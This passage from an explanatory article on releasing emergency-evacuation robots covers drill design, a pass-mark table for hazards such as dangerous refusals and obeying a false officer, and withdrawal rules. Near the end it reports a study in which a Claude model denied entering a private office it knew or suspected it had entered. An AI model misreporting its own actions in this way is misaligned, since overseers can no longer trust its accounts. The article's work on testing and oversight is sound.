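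The same problem affects the clean-record calculation. If 300 people take part in 75 groups of four and each group always acts together, there are only 75 independent cases. A record with no dangerous outcomes would then be consistent with a true rate of up to 3.9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Existing results are also less certain for this reason. The surprise-alarm study by Nayyar and colleagues had 112 participants but fewer independent cases, because some took part in groups.

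### Drills and supervised use

Full drills test conditions that a laboratory lacks, such as poor radio reception and staff doing several jobs at once. They should include the disabled people who use the building, with the helpers and equipment named in their evacuation plans. When the staircase is busy, someone should make a request that the robot has to refuse, so that observers can count how many people stop to watch. Wagner expects evacuation robots to need yearly tests, like other emergency equipment.

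After the drills, the robot can work under supervision, at first only giving information. A single building won't have enough evacuations during this stage to show that the rate of dangerous refusals is low. At two alarms a year, it would take 150 years to observe 300 evacuations, so operators need to pool their records.

A robot's human supervisor can also follow bad advice. In an incident recorded in the AI Incident Database, a remote operator took control of a Serve Robotics delivery robot at an intersection and stopped it at police tape, but drove on after bystanders lifted the tape and waved the robot through. The company's chief executive said the robot would never have crossed on its own. Drills should therefore also test the human operators, by having a few confident strangers give them bad advice.

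### The release checklist

Rumaisa Azeem, who worked on the study of mobility aids, wants AI that directs robots around vulnerable people to meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug (King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*). An operator can start by setting pass marks that describe what happens to people. "Behaved as designed" is too weak a pass mark. According to FindLaw, DoorDash used that phrase about a delivery robot that rolled into an active police perimeter, on the grounds that the robot had stopped and waited there.

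The pass marks below are suggestions, since no standard sets them.

| Hazard | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Dangerous refusal | None in 300 different scripted scenarios, and none in the last two drills |
| Leading people to a blocked exit | The robot detects the blockage in 59 out of 59 varied trials, which shows with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such blockages |
| Obeying a false officer | The robot carries out no unverified change of route in 300 varied attempts |
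| Obstructing a door | At least 95% as many people get through per minute as without the robot |
| Losing track of someone it left behind | The control room has the right location for every such person, in every drill |
| Using force | The software has no command for pushing people or holding them back |

If the robot fails, the operator should fix the fault and restart the count with new scenarios. Otherwise the robot may pass only because its developers adjusted it to the old ones.

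Before release, the operator should also confirm that:

- a named person is on duty whenever the building is open, and has taken over and stopped every robot during a drill
- firefighters can switch a robot off by hand and move it without a password
- the log records every refusal, including the request, the sensor readings, the reason, the software version and what the person did next
- staff review the log after each drill with some of the people whose requests the robot refused
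- any legal approval the robot needs covers its emergency mode as well as its daily job.

The log should come from sensors and ordinary software, because an AI model's own account may be false. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in simulated situations designed to expose failures. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Logs will contain voices and medical details, so the operator should limit who can read them and delete what the reviews don't need.

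The operator should withdraw the robot immediately after an injury it may have caused, a dangerous refusal, or any attempt to use force. The operator should also withdraw it if someone changes the AI model or the refusal rule without repeating the scripted scenarios, if building work makes the map out of date, if the yearly test is overdue, or if nobody is available to take over. Staff should then park the robot away from the exits with its lights and arrows off.
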